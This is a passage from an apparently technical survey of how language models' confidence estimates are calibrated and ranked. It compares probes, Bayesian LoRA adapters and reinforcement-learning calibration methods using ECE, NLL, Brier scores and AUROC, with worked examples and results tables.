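Both groups also read only the last layer, and another layer may work better. In Cacioli's Gemma experiment, the middle layer gave better results than the last one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and found the best ranking in layers 19 to 24. The failures of last-layer probes on open-ended questions therefore don't show whether the information was missing from the frozen model or just harder to read.

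The probes' success is also imperfect evidence that the signal is already in the model. Every probe here was trained on graded answers, so it may have learned only which topics the model gets wrong, even if the model contains no estimate of its own reliability. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes on the forecasting model already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, as high as their chosen probe reached late in the reasoning. This result and Xiao and colleagues' question-only adapters suggest that much of what probes and adapters learn is how hard the questions are for the model.

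P(True) avoids this objection because it involves no grades, so the 0.669 on Llama is evidence of a judgement the untuned model can already make. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* provides similar evidence for the same model. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence matched its uncertainty over the answer options better than chance, and instruction tuning and LoRA both improved the match. This measures agreement with the model's own uncertainty rather than with the truth.

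A good way to separate the two views is to measure a probe and the model's output both before and after training. If training only repairs the readout, the output should improve and the probe should not. Sarfati and colleagues come closest to this with Qwen3 8B. They trained it by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems and state calibrated confidence, then compared it with the original model on 580 answers to competition problems:

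| | Token probability AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.752 | 0.894 |
| After training | 0.865 | 0.929 |

The output gained 0.113 and the probe 0.035, which is roughly what we would expect if training mostly improved the readout and added a little to the signal. But the two models gave different answers, and some of the questions used to train the probe may have appeared in the reinforcement learning. On the trained model, the probe still ranks answers better than any other signal tested, so even training aimed at calibration left some of the available information unused.

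## Calibrating answer probabilities with Bayesian adapters

The adapters discussed so far were trained to make a model's confidence accurate. More often, people use LoRA to teach a model a task, such as answering multiple-choice science questions, and take the probability of the option it picks as its confidence. When the training set is small, this probability tends to be close to 1 even for wrong answers. In the Bayesian view, this overconfidence comes from relying on a single set of adapter weights when many others would fit the data about as well. Bayesian methods therefore average the predictions of several plausible sets.

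### What ordinary fine-tuning does to calibration

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* shows how large the problem can be. Its experiments used ordinary LoRA to tune Llama 2 7B separately on six datasets of commonsense and science questions. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) later used the same datasets and listed their sizes in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*.

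| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 67.4% | 31.2% | 98.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 66.3% | 31.0% | 97.3% |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 84.7% | 13.4% | 98.1% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 73.4% | 23.0% | 96.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.8% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 86.1% | 4.0% | 90.1% |

The last column is the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident throughout. It is about 98% on the three smallest datasets, where accuracy ranges from 66% to 85%. Training lasted 5,000 steps of four questions each, enough to cover the smallest dataset about 31 times and BoolQ about twice. This repetition probably explains much of the overconfidence.

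The low rank of the adapters doesn't seem to be the cause. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, ECE was 7.2% with full fine-tuning and 3.6% with LoRA. On SST-2, a sentiment test, it was 3.5% with full fine-tuning and 4.6% with LoRA. LoRA had lower ECE on three other tasks and higher ECE on one, but most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs.

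Trojan and Gebala also found that calibration worsened with longer training, even while task scores were still rising. In one variant, they froze the $A$ matrices at their random starting values and had a small transformer generate the $B$ matrices. ECE on SST-2 was 2.8%, compared with 4.6% for ordinary LoRA, and accuracy was 0.4 points lower. Freezing $A$ did not help when a simpler network generated $B$, so it is not a dependable fix.

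Fine-tuning can also change what a confidence score measures. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports tests on six models fine-tuned for translation, reading comprehension and maths. It describes the training only as supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to LoRA. On the reading task, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs became worse but more confident between the first epoch and the end of training, while only 12% became better but less confident. The proposed explanation is that outputs resembling the training data become more probable whether or not they are right. For BART, one of the smaller models, confidence rose only weakly with similarity to the training data, and on only two of the three tasks.

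The study's main result is that "calibration", its term for a measure of ranking, got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This near-even split is partly an artefact, because some of the 12 scores measure confidence and others measure uncertainty, and the study doesn't reverse the sign for the uncertainty scores. For BART's translations, the ranking measure rose by 0.209 for token probability and fell by 0.208 for token entropy. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the study counts the second as a decline. For average token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in maths.

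### Averaging over several adapters

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $\theta$ the adapter weights. The Bayesian approach gives each possible $\theta$ a probability $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, called the posterior, which is high for weights that fit the data and are plausible in advance. The prediction for a question $x$ averages over all of them. In practice, one samples $M$ sets of weights and runs the model once with each:

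$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m).$$

Suppose five sampled adapters give these probabilities to option A on two questions with two options each:

| | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
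| Question 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Adapter 1 alone assigns very high probabilities to its answers on both questions. Averaging across adapters leaves Question 2 at 0.95, because the adapters give similar probabilities, and lowers Question 1 to 0.73. This reverses which question has the higher probability, which no strictly increasing rescaling of Adapter 1's probabilities could do. Bayesian adapters could therefore improve ranking as well as calibration if the adapters' probabilities differ more on questions the model gets wrong.

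Papers in this area usually report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) alongside accuracy and ECE. If $y_i$ is the correct option for question $i$,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss on test questions, and lower is better. If B is the right answer to Question 1, Adapter 1 has a penalty of $-\log 0.02 = 3.91$ and the average has a penalty of $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. If A is right, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.31.

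Because $-\log$ is convex, averaging the probabilities predicted by several adapters always gives an NLL no higher than the adapters' mean NLL, even if their disagreements are meaningless. Comparing the averaged model with a single well-chosen adapter is a more demanding test.

The simplest way to get several adapters is to train each one separately. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained five on LLaMA 13B, each with a different random start and a different order of training questions. Each adapter takes about 30 megabytes, whereas each member of an ensemble of complete models would take 25 gigabytes. The adapter ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter.

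However, the ensembles remained badly overconfident on small datasets. With 411 training questions from the science and maths part of MMLU, the ensemble was right 41% of the time and had an ECE of 40%. All five adapters started from the same model and memorised the same questions, so they probably made many of the same confident mistakes. Strong weight decay on the $B$ matrices, which pulls them towards zero, improved calibration further but usually reduced accuracy.

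### Putting a distribution on the weights

Laplace-LoRA, the method in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, needs only one trained adapter. It works out how far the weights could move without fitting the training data much worse:

1. Train an adapter in the usual way, giving weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$.
2. Estimate how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ in each direction. The method uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ for this.
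3. Approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred on $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ with covariance $\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$. Directions that hardly affect the fit get a large variance, and $\lambda$ limits how large it can be.
4. Treat the logits as a linear function of the weights near $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. They then have a normal distribution too, so one can sample logits, apply softmax to each sample and average the probabilities.

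A rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 6 million weights, so the full matrix $F$ would have about 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore treats each layer separately and compresses that layer's part of the matrix. It can choose $\lambda$ from the training data alone, without held-out questions.

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation, 2024) learns the uncertainty during training. As Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, describe it, BLoB keeps $B$ fixed in value for any given model and gives every entry of $A$ its own mean and variance. Training maximises

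$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid A, B)\right] - \text{KL}\left[q(A) \,\|\, p(A)\right],$$

where $q(A)$ is the learned distribution and $p(A)$ is a prior chosen in advance. The first term rewards fitting the data. The second penalises departures from the prior, so the variances don't simply shrink to zero.

C-LoRA makes the distribution of the weights depend on the question, whereas BLoB uses the same distribution for every question. Rahmati and colleagues insert a small $r \times r$ matrix $E_x$ between the two LoRA matrices, so the update becomes $B E_x A$. A small neural network takes the activations at each layer as input and outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of $E_x$. At rank 8, $E_x$ has 64 random entries for each adapted matrix, whereas $A$ has 32,768 entries in a layer of width 4,096. Replacing the network with one distribution for all questions raised average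 ECE on the six datasets from 4.9% to 11.5%.

Zhang and colleagues place the uncertainty on the rank instead. A LoRA update is a sum of $r$ simple components, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Their method, DALorRA, gives each component a switch $z_j$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j.$$

Training learns the probability that each switch is on, together with $A$ and $B$. At test time, the method samples ten settings of the switches and averages the predictions. It adds only 520 trainable parameters to Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off a fixed number of components at random gave worse results than learning the probabilities, and the best number to switch off differed between tasks.

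### Results on familiar questions

The table averages results over the six datasets. Rahmati and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, and Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B. "Mean weights" is a single run with the average weights. All other Bayesian results use ten samples.

| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary LoRA | 77.7% | 19.7% | 1.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, ensemble | 78.6% | 17.7% | 1.30 |
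| Llama 2 7B, BLoB, mean weights | 78.2% | 13.1% | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B, BLoB | 76.5% | 6.0% | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, C-LoRA, mean weights | 76.7% | 6.3% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, C-LoRA | 75.3% | 4.9% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA | 85.1% | 12.1% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ensemble | 85.8% | 10.2% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLoB | 84.5% | 4.7% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, C-LoRA | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.55 |
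| Llama 3.1 8B, DALorRA | 85.1% | 4.1% | 0.43 |

Bayesian adapters clearly improve calibration on both models, but some reduce accuracy. On Llama 2, C-LoRA's accuracy is 2.4 points lower than ordinary LoRA's on average, and 4.1 points lower on the medium Winogrande dataset. Sampling accounts for part of the loss. Averaging ten samples instead of using the mean weights lowers BLoB's accuracy by 1.6 points, but cuts its ECE by more than half. DALorRA has the best results here, with the same average accuracy as ordinary LoRA and about a third of its ECE.

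Shorter training may explain some of C-LoRA's success on Llama 2. Rahmati and colleagues trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most datasets and the other methods for 5,000, and longer training tends to worsen overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1, C-LoRA did much worse than BLoB.

The table omits Laplace-LoRA because later papers' results for it look wrong. Rahmati and colleagues report an ECE of 45.9% for it on ARC Easy with Llama 2, but the original paper reports 5.4%. In the original tests, it cut ECE on the small Winogrande dataset from 31.2% to 2.1% and hardly changed accuracy.

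Temperature scaling is a strong competitor to all of these methods. The Laplace-LoRA paper held out a fifth of the training data to fit a single temperature for the ordinary adapter, and used the same questions to set $\lambda$. Average NLL over the six datasets was 1.42 for ordinary LoRA, 0.60 with a temperature and 0.57 with Laplace-LoRA, so temperature scaling gave about 97% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement in NLL. Laplace-LoRA still had the lower ECE on five of the six datasets.

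Rahmati and colleagues found similar results. C-LoRA had an average ECE of 4.0% with mean weights and a fitted temperature, compared with 4.9% when averaging ten samples. Their temperature-scaling comparison does not include ordinary LoRA, so it doesn't show how much C-LoRA adds to temperature scaling, the fix that needs the least compute.

### Results on unfamiliar questions

Both groups also tuned models on OpenBookQA and tested them on other datasets. On the ARC questions, which are similar to OpenBookQA, the gains largely held up. DALorRA had an ECE of 3.8% on ARC Easy, compared with 10.8% for ordinary LoRA. College chemistry and physics were much harder. Each cell gives the chemistry result, then the physics result:

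| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary LoRA | 41.0%, 33.0% | 29.7%, 36.2% | 1.81, 1.86 |
| Llama 2 7B, BLoB | 44.0%, 33.7% | 12.6%, 17.6% | 1.35, 1.46 |
| Llama 2 7B, C-LoRA | 41.0%, 31.0% | 12.5%, 18.2% | 1.31, 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA | 45.8%, 42.4% | 32.5%, 38.4% | 1.91, 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLoB | 43.8%, 47.0% | 14.8%, 12.3% | 1.23, 1.28 |
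| Llama 3.1 8B, C-LoRA | 45.6%, 40.4% | 26.5%, 30.3% | 1.66, 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DALorRA | 50.0%, 47.2% | 14.6%, 15.5% | 1.25, 1.25 |

BLoB and DALorRA more than halve the ECE of ordinary LoRA in every case, but their ECE of 12% to 18% is still poor. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% gives an NLL of $\log 4 = 1.39$. On physics, every method tested on Llama 2 has a worse NLL than this baseline. BLoB and DALorRA on Llama 3.1 beat it by a small margin. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so the differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

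### What the likelihood can show about ranking

NLL depends on both calibration and ranking, so we can't tell from a large drop which of the two improved. Forecasters B and C from the opening example rank answers identically. If we score their confidence that each answer is right, B's NLL is 0.47 and C's is 0.56, and the whole difference comes from C's exaggerated confidence. Models tuned with ordinary LoRA are overconfident too, so most of the NLL gains in these papers could come from correcting that. The small gap that remains after temperature scaling could come from better ranking, slightly higher accuracy, or a better spread of probability over the other options.

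With two options per question, NLL can sometimes show that confidence carries some information about correctness. A model with accuracy $a$ that gave every answer a confidence of $a$ would have an NLL of

$$H(a) = -a \log a - (1-a)\log(1-a).$$

If confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the expected NLL cannot be lower than $H(a)$, the binary entropy of the accuracy $a$. On BoolQ, DALorRA with Llama 3.1 has an accuracy of 89.4%, which gives $H(a) = 0.34$. Its NLL is 0.27, so its confidence must vary with correctness. On the small Winogrande dataset, its NLL is 0.58 and $H(a)$ is 0.53, so a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would have given a lower NLL. DALorRA might still rank those answers usefully, because a few very confident mistakes can raise NLL a lot.

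Comparing AUROC would show directly whether Bayesian adapters rank right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary LoRA does, but neither the main results for Laplace-LoRA and C-LoRA nor the HypeLoRA comparison includes it. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC, but it measures how well confidence separates unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. These studies therefore can't settle the question.

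### From answer options to free-form answers

The averaging formula assumes that all the sampled adapters choose from the same list of options. It gives the probability of an option such as "B", whereas Kapoor and colleagues' calibration tuning gives the probability that a particular written answer is correct. With free-form answers, each sampled adapter may write a different sentence, so averaging has the paraphrase problem, which a separate judge avoids.

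The two approaches also respond to different sources of error. Sampled adapters disagree where the training data leave the adapter weights uncertain. But they all share the same frozen model, so if that model learned something false in pre-training, they may all repeat it with high confidence. A judge trained on graded answers could learn that the model tends to be wrong on such questions.

Zhang and colleagues tried Bayesian adapters on free-form answers to TriviaQA questions. They generated several answers with different sampled weights and used the share that matched exactly as the confidence. This test does report AUROC for right against wrong answers:

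| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA | 62.6% | 10.1% | 0.784 |
| BLoB | 64.4% | 4.5% | 0.819 |
| DALorRA | 66.9% | 5.2% | 0.821 |

The gap between BLoB and DALorRA is much smaller than the variation between runs. The test also doesn't include ordinary LoRA, which could produce a confidence the same way, by sampling several answers from one adapter. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, agreement between ten samples from Llama 3 8B had the same AUROC of 0.821 without any Bayesian adapter. The models and grading differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the ranking performance here may come from sampling several answers rather than from uncertainty in the weights.

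## Whether calibration costs ranking

Tests of Bayesian adapters rarely include AUROC, so they can't show whether better calibration worsens ranking. Studies that report both measures disagree, partly because researchers use "trade-off" for two different results. Sometimes AUROC falls below its value before training, which means that training damaged the ranking. More often AUROC rises, but the method with the lowest ECE isn't the one with the highest AUROC.

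The dispute predates calibration tuning. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2022 that many popular methods for calibrating image classifiers did not help to tell right classifications from wrong ones, and that some made it harder. But image classifiers pick from a fixed list of labels, so this finding isn't evidence about language models that judge their answers or state a confidence.

### What the Brier score rewards

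Calibration tuning often minimises a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and in theory that should improve ranking as well as calibration. To see why, sort the answers into groups that share the same confidence. Group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of all answers, each with confidence $p_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of them are right. The average penalty within the group is

$$a_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-a_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k),$$

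by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

Let $a$ be the overall accuracy, which is the weighted average of the $a_k$. Their variance is $\sum_k w_k a_k^2 - a^2$, so the last sum equals $a(1-a)$ minus that variance:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

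Reliability measures miscalibration as ECE does, but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so changing the confidences doesn't affect it.

This comparison adds a fourth forecaster, D, to the three from the opening example. D splits the answers into the same halves as B but gives them confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, which is closer to how an untrained model states its confidence. Uncertainty is 0.24 for all four.

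| Forecaster | Confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 always | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.988 or 0.155 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 0.164 | 0.8125 |
| D | 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.184 | 0.09 | 0.334 | 0.8125 |

If a calibrated forecaster merges two groups with shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, reliability stays at zero but the Brier score rises by

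$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}(a_1 - a_2)^2.$$

For B's two halves this is 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09, exactly the difference between A and B. A model that can tell two groups apart therefore always gets a better Brier score by giving them different confidences. ECE offers no such reward. (Resolution alone ignores order. If B swapped its two confidences, resolution would still be 0.09 while AUROC fell to 0.19. But reliability would jump to 0.36, so the Brier score does punish a reversed ranking.)

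This argument applies to the best possible score, and training may stop well short of it. Suppose a model starts as D and training turns it into A. Its ECE falls from 34.5% to zero and its Brier score improves from 0.334 to 0.24, but its AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.5. The loss falls even though the ranking gets worse, because the model gains much more from better reliability than it loses in resolution.

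### What AUROC can hide

A model's confidence can have resolution even if the model doesn't judge its answers at all. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has its own chance $p$ of a right answer, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The simulated confidence is $p$, so it is the same for all ten answers to a question, right or wrong. This confidence has an ECE of 1%, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

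These figures follow from the set-up. Right answers come more often from easy questions, so among them $p$ has density $2p$, and among wrong answers it has density $2(1-p)$. The chance that a random right answer has the higher confidence is

$$\int_0^1 2p \left(\int_0^p 2(1-q)\,dq\right) dp = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The resolution is the variance of $p$, which is 1/12, so the Brier score is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6.

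An AUROC of 0.83 is higher than that of most tuned models in the studies so far, but it depends heavily on which questions are in the test. On questions with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the same score has an AUROC of only 0.57. A method's AUROC could therefore rise even as the method loses all its ability to judge answers, or fall because the mix of questions has changed.

Real confidence scores seem to have some of this weakness. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models and found that most gave similar values to answers with different meanings. Results from the question-only adapters that Xiao and colleagues trained also suggest this weakness.

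Calibration training can weaken a model's ranking of right answers above wrong ones in at least four ways. It can turn different confidences into ties, use too few graded answers for the model to learn more than its average accuracy, use reinforcement learning that rarely tries low confidence values, or set the same target for every answer to a question.

### Compression and ties

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, describe a trade-off between calibration and discrimination and blame confidence compression, the crowding of confidences into a narrow range. They used rank-8 LoRA to tune two models that read images, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B, on 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. These are the results on 3,000 new questions from the same collection:

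| Method | MedGemma ECE | MedGemma AUROC | Qwen2-VL ECE | Qwen2-VL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.6% | 0.628 | 38.1% | 0.567 |
| SteerConf (prompting only) | 5.0% | 0.693 | 8.2% | 0.705 |
| ConfTuner (LoRA) | 7.4% | 0.708 | 6.8% | 0.860 |
| Their own method (LoRA) | 18.4% | 0.926 | 13.6% | 0.884 |

SteerConf combines the confidences a model states under several differently worded prompts. It is the main example of the trade-off, with a low ECE but a middling AUROC. MedGemma gets about 70% of these questions right, so a method that gives nearly every answer a confidence around 0.7 will look well calibrated. SteerConf's confidence averaged 0.71 on right answers and 0.58 on wrong ones, while the new method's averaged 0.72 and 0.32.

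This is weak evidence that calibration training weakens ranking. Even SteerConf, which involves no training, improved AUROC over the untrained models. ConfTuner, which uses LoRA, improved both ECE and AUROC on both models. On Qwen2-VL, it had half the ECE of the new method and nearly the same AUROC.

The new method's high ECE has a more specific cause. Its loss includes an "anchor" term that pulls every confidence towards 0.5, and for MedGemma this term has a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the Brier term. For an answer with chance $p$ of being right, the confidence that minimises these two terms together is

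$$0.2\,p + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.2\,p + 0.4,$$

so an answer that is 90% likely to be right would get 0.58. Another term in the loss spreads the confidences out again, but MedGemma's average still came to about 64% when its accuracy was 80.5%. That gap of 16 points accounts for most of the ECE of 18.4%. A simple correction fitted on held-out questions could remove much of it without touching the AUROC.

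The term that spreads the confidences out also separates right answers from wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues show the model four versions of each question, with the real image or a black one, and with the original or altered options. The term penalises the model when its confidence changes by more or less than its accuracy does between two versions. Without it, MedGemma's AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.736, while its ECE improved only from 18.4% to 16.6%. On Qwen2-VL, removing the term made both measures worse. (The comparison with other methods flatters the AUROC a little, because MedGemma's accuracy also rose by ten points, so the methods are ranking different answers.)

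A narrow range of confidences does not by itself lower AUROC, because squeezing every value towards the middle keeps the order. AUROC suffers when nearby values merge, which is more likely on a coarse scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to state its confidence on four different scales. Ten levels gave nearly the same AUROC as the finer scales, but three levels gave a clearly lower one. The average on eight maths benchmarks was 0.796 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.841 with digits from 0 to 9, 0.861 with probabilities in steps of 0.05, and 0.863 in steps of 0.01.

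### Too few graded answers

A few graded answers are enough to estimate how often a model is right overall, but learning which answers are right takes many more. A model trained on a small set might therefore learn little beyond its average accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens and proposes a two-stage method, EliCal, to avoid it.

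EliCal puts rank-8 LoRA adapters on every linear layer of a frozen model and adds a small output layer that predicts, from the question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly. In the first stage, the target is how often 20 sampled answers agree with the model's main answer. This needs no answer key, so the researchers could use over 560,000 questions. In the second stage, the target is the share of answers that are actually right, for as few as 1,000 questions. They compared this with training on the graded questions alone. The results are for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over new questions from the five training datasets:

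| Method | Graded questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0 | 37% | 0.672 |
| Agreement among samples | 0 | 16% | 0.736 |
| Grades only | 1,000 | 15% | 0.734 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 5% | 0.844 |
| Grades only | over 560,000 | not listed | 0.862 |
| EliCal | over 560,000 | not listed | 0.865 |

In Ni and colleagues' figures for 1,000 questions, training on grades alone has three times the ECE of EliCal and a lower AUROC. This contradicts their summary, which says that the two methods reach similarly low ECE in most cases and that having few grades hurts only AUROC. A shortage of grades therefore hurts both measures, rather than improving calibration at the expense of ranking. Even then, AUROC is still higher than that of the untrained model's stated confidence. With enough grades, the AUROC gap between the two methods almost disappears.

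The same pattern holds for other models. With 1,000 graded questions, EliCal scores 0.833 on Qwen2.5 14B and 0.795 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.745 and 0.749 for training on grades alone. The researchers chose which stage of training to keep using these same test questions, so all the trained results are probably slightly too high.

The study's best example of low ECE with poor ranking is Thermometer, a method based on temperature scaling that uses no adapters. It had an ECE of 6% but an AUROC of only 0.595. Methods of this type mostly used temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered every confidence until the average was close to the accuracy. The resulting confidences look a lot like Forecaster A's.

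### Confidences that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually writes, and most models almost never write a low confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. They then trained Qwen3 8B with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), whose reward is

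$$R = y - (p - y)^2,$$

one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. Their account of the training does not mention LoRA.

As training with RLCR and two similar methods, CoCA and DCPO, went on, calibration improved but ranking got worse. Across the three methods, ECE fell from about 24–26% to 8–14%, and AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The fall in AUROC is real and looks like the move from D to A.

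The researchers explain it with the mathematics of the update. For one answer, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected calibration reward for writing it, and $J$ the average of these rewards over all the values the model might write. The gradient for the logit $\eta_i$ of that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A value the model rarely writes therefore gets a tiny update, however good it would be. If one value has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the gradient magnitudes across all values add up to at most $2\varepsilon$.

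Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 with probability 98% and 0.3 with probability 2%. The expected Brier penalties are 0.6325 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. The gradient for 0.3 is about 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 13 times larger. About 85% of eight-sample batches would contain no 0.3.

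Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each of about 37,000 maths questions, replaced the confidence in each answer with a target, and picked the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. This balancing matters because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from every answer but reasoning only from the right ones. Each cell in the table gives the average over eight maths benchmarks without CalibSFT, then with it. Before any training, the model had an ECE of 34.4% and an AUROC of 0.719.

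| Reinforcement learning method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.5% → 8.6% | 0.824 → 0.863 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 16.9% → 14.3% | 0.811 → 0.870 |
| CoCA | 20.0% → 18.5% | 0.807 → 0.856 |
| DCPO | 12.2% → 10.4% | 0.782 → 0.851 |
| C3RL | 28.1% → 14.4% | 0.684 → 0.797 |

CalibSFT improved every method on both measures. Without it, RLCR, CoCA and DCPO finished with a higher AUROC than the untrained model, and only C3RL finished lower. These results without CalibSFT are more surprising because they contradict the training curves.

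The choice of questions is a likely explanation. During training, RLCR, CoCA and DCPO discard any question for which all eight sampled answers are right or all are wrong. If the curves come from the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest and hardest ones, where knowing how hard a question is helps most. The simulation showed that this alone can reduce an AUROC from 0.83 to 0.57. The curves may therefore show that reinforcement learning does little to separate right from wrong answers to similar questions, while the benchmarks show that it teaches the model which questions are hard.

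The gradient argument shows that escaping a narrow range of confidences is slow, but not that it is impossible. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' LoRA version of Rewarding Doubt also started from mostly high confidences, and it still improved the ranking a great deal. CalibSFT provides a wide range of confidences, but it also gives the model information from 1.8 million graded answers. It raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799 before any reinforcement learning, so some of its benefit probably comes from that information rather than from better exploration.

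### One target for every answer to a question

The success rate on a question is a tempting target because it is less noisy than a single grade. However, it is the same for every answer to that question, so it gives the model no reason to rate a right answer above a wrong one. CalibSFT compromises by mixing the two. If $q$ is the success rate over the 50 samples and $y$ is the grade of one answer, its target is

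$$c^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)\,y,$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, right answers have a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. Compared with using the grades alone, mixing reduces the variance of the targets by about 73%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the mixed target keeps the best confidence for each question equal to the model's success rate on that question, but it doesn't keep the best confidence for each answer equal to that answer's chance of being right. Suppose the reasoning behind one answer makes it 95% likely to be right, on a question the model usually gets right only 20% of the time. The expected target is then about 0.51 × 0.95 + 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.58, which is far too low. The mixture improves ranking within a question but makes calibration somewhat worse, so the two aims conflict slightly here.

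Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared different targets under one training procedure. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on maths problems with numerical answers, and do not mention LoRA. CALIBER asks for two confidences. The one before the reasoning has the success rate as its target, and the one after the answer has that answer's own grade. The other rows are simplified versions of earlier methods. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, on 1,000 new problems of the same kind:

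| What the training rewards | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20.8%, 0.644 | 13.7%, 0.609 |
| Right answers only | 21.1%, 0.502 | 16.2%, 0.528 |
| Confidence after the answer, own grade (RLCR) | 9.2%, 0.753 | 2.9%, 0.807 |
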